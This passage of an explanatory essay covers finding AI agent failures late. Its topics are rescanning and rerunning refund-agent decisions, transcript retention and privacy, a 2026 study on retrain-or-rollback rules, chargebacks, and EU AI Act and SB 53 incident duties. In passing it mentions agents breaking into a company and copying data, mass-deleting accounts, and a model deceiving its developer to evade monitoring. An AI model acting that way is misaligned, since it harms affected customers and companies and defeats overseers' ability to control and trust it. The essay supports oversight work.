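Supervisors can order a bank to do a much larger look-back if its monitoring has failed. Analysts then go through months or years of transactions and have to judge each one without a victim to ask. By the time of a look-back like U.S. Bank's, much of the money has presumably been moved elsewhere, so the search mainly helps the police and shows how serious the failure was.

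An operator of AI agents can rescan its stored transcripts, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. It can also run the same decisions again, which neither kind of financial investigator can do. Suppose 1,200 refunds since 1 March depended on the misread clause, and 180 of them were wrong. Reviewing all 1,200 would take 400 hours, or six weeks of the marketplace's review time. If a corrected agent decides them all again and disagrees with the original decision in 200 cases, reviewers can check those 200 in a week.

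This search is efficient because 15% of these refunds are bad, compared with the usual 0.03%. The company should start with the cases most like the confirmed one, then widen the search to other clauses, departments and versions until it finds no more bad refunds. It should also sample the cases where the two agents agreed. If it checks 59 of the remaining 1,000 and all are correct, up to about 50 of the others could still be wrong, so it may want to check more.

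A company can also rescan old transcripts whenever a better model becomes available, without waiting for a complaint. At one cent per transcript, rescanning 13 weeks of refund sessions would cost $13,000. The newer model may detect misbehavior that the old monitor missed, but it can't detect a harm that left no trace in the session, such as an empty box.

### Records and what they cost in privacy

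A look-back uses the same log that traces a single complaint to a session. Recording the monitor's version and the clause the agent applied also helps. Without the clause, someone would have to read all 600,000 requests from the six weeks to find the 1,200 that matter. To rerun a decision, the company also needs the customer's messages and photos and whatever the agent saw in other systems at the time.

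Companies also have to keep records long enough to investigate a late discovery. The EU AI Act will require them to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Anthropic found its January break-in after about seven months.

But these transcripts contain names, home addresses, photos of people's homes and sometimes medical reasons for returning a product. A company that keeps them for a year has 5.2 million on file, four times as many as if it kept them for 13 weeks, and an intruder can steal them all. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and the possibility of wanting to search the transcripts one day is a weak justification for keeping them.

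The company could keep its short records for two years and full transcripts for about six months. It could also keep a random 1% of transcripts for longer, with names and addresses removed. If a fault affected 300 refunds, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of them, and one is enough to learn that the fault existed. The short records would then show whom to repay. The sample is much less useful for very rare misbehavior. Once the company confirms a serious case, it should stop deleting any records that might relate to the case.

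### When to retrain, alert or roll back

A company that sees an agent's error rate rise can change the agent, restore the previous version, or keep the current one and watch it more closely. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for choosing among these responses when labels arrive late.

Their method retrains a model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels for the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions is not met, the method alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles 20% of the cases, then all of them, while the method compares it with the old one. If the retrained model does worse, the method restores the old model.

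The method waits for late labels three times, once before retraining and once in each of the two trial stages. With the study's settings, a full cycle takes about 6,390 cases, 2,400 of which pass while it waits for labels. If labels took 30 days to arrive, the waiting alone would take 90 days, so a company that replaces its agent every month would never finish a cycle.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared their method with six alternatives on 13 streams of data, such as electricity prices and flight delays, and it fell short of their expectation that it would beat simpler methods almost everywhere. When one retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm gave the best results on every stream. Their method beat both of these, and doing nothing, on four streams, but only within a limited range of retraining costs. On one stream the range was 41 to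 1,013 wrong predictions, and on the other three it began between 146 and 237. If correcting and testing the refund agent costs $10,000, that equals 125 wrong payments, which is inside the range on one stream and below it on the other three.

Removing the trial stages, which also removed the rollbacks, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, apparently because the trials rejected many models that would have helped. In the test designed for rollback, where the incoming data was subtly corrupted, the method restored old models but finished behind both kinds of frequent retraining in all 30 runs. Its clearest advantage was fewer unnecessary retrainings. On one stream, it retrained twice on average before the first deliberate change in the data, compared with 17 times for retraining at every alarm.

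These results are a good reason not to assume that the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks. They are weaker evidence against trial stages for AI agents, because the study weighted every error equally. If one error in 10,000 deletes a customer's records, a trial that rejects several good versions may still be worthwhile. The study also rolled back only models still on trial, so it did not test the situation on 12 April, when a company discovers that a version it fully adopted six weeks earlier is faulty.

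The company should probably choose its response based on the cause of the errors. If they began with a new version, the company should restore the old one. If customers have invented a new false story, the old version will probably accept it too, so the company has to change the agent or the monitor. If too few labels have arrived to identify the cause, the company can review more cases and wait.

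### Who bears the loss

Chargebacks are an established way to return money from card payments after a late discovery. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $200 jacket online. The cardholder disputes the charge, and their bank refunds the $200 and reclaims it from the shop's bank through the card network. The shop's bank takes the money from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides. The deadline for many kinds of dispute is about 120 days.

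The rules also determine which company bears the loss. The shop usually pays for fraud in an online purchase, but if the buyer passed an additional identity check, the cardholder's bank usually pays. Since 2015, losses from counterfeit cards used in US shops have generally fallen on whichever side hasn't adopted chip technology. Each company therefore has a financial reason to adopt the protection it controls. US law limits the cardholder's own loss from unauthorized use of a credit card to $50.

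Nothing comparable exists for mistakes by AI agents. They fit poorly into the existing dispute categories, and no common rule divides the loss between the model's developer, the company that runs the agent, the user and the seller, so contracts and courts have to settle each case. A chargeback also returns only money, so it can't restore deleted files or make a published address private again.

The marketplace can at least set money aside, as banks sometimes require of shops with many chargebacks. At its usual rate of 30 wrong payments a week, and with the reporting shares given earlier, about 107 wrong payments from the past 13 weeks are still unreported at any time. A reserve of about $8,600 would cover them. If the company also promises to repay sellers within a fixed time, they have more reason to report errors.

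### Legal duties

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. Providers must usually report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, but they have 10 days for a death and two days for the most disruptive cases.

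Lawmakers have since postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, and sources disagree about when they apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two new dates for incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. The central bank's reading seems more likely to be correct, since the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet.

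The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. A company that developed both the model and the system will generally report to the EU's AI Office, which can also order companies to retain data. Under draft guidance described by Taylor Wessing (2025), a company that uses a high-risk system would have to tell the system's provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. Before informing the authorities, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect the later investigation. Saving a copy of the system before containing a fault should make it easier to comply.

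Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, including loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If an agent broke into a company and copied its data but nobody was hurt, the incident would probably not qualify.

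None of these duties would normally apply to the marketplace's refund agent. The fixed deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that finds a break-in after seven months and reports it within two weeks can still be on time. Article 72 should eventually reduce such delays by requiring providers to look for problems, but it doesn't set a maximum time for finding them.

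### Harm that late detection cannot limit

Finding a fault late can prevent it from happening again, but can't undo the first occurrence. If an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, publishes a witness's address or helps someone build a weapon, the worst harm has occurred before any outcome signal exists. A late discovery may still help people protect themselves, for example by changing stolen passwords.

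A clean history is also poor evidence of safety when a single mistake could be ruinous. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 transfers of $5 million each without a mistake. The 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still about 0.3%, which would mean an average of three mistakes in the next 1,000 transfers. If a single $5 million loss would bankrupt the company, it can't wait for better data.

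A small fault in AI agents can do a lot of harm the first time it occurs, because many copies may act on it at once. A new version that misidentifies unused accounts could delete 10,000 of them overnight, before any customer complains. Limiting the agents to 50 deletions an hour would give people time to notice. Rate limits can therefore make outcome monitoring useful against this kind of harm, but not when a single action is catastrophic.

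The Singapore AI Safety Institute's report argues that society has to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent them, because incidents keep getting through. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For irreversible actions, prevention has to come first. Before delegating an action, a company should ask whether it could still undo the action when the label arrives, and whether it could bear the loss if the first mistake were the worst one. If it could do neither, it needs a reliable check before the action, approval from a person who has time to examine the action, or an agent that doesn't have the necessary access.
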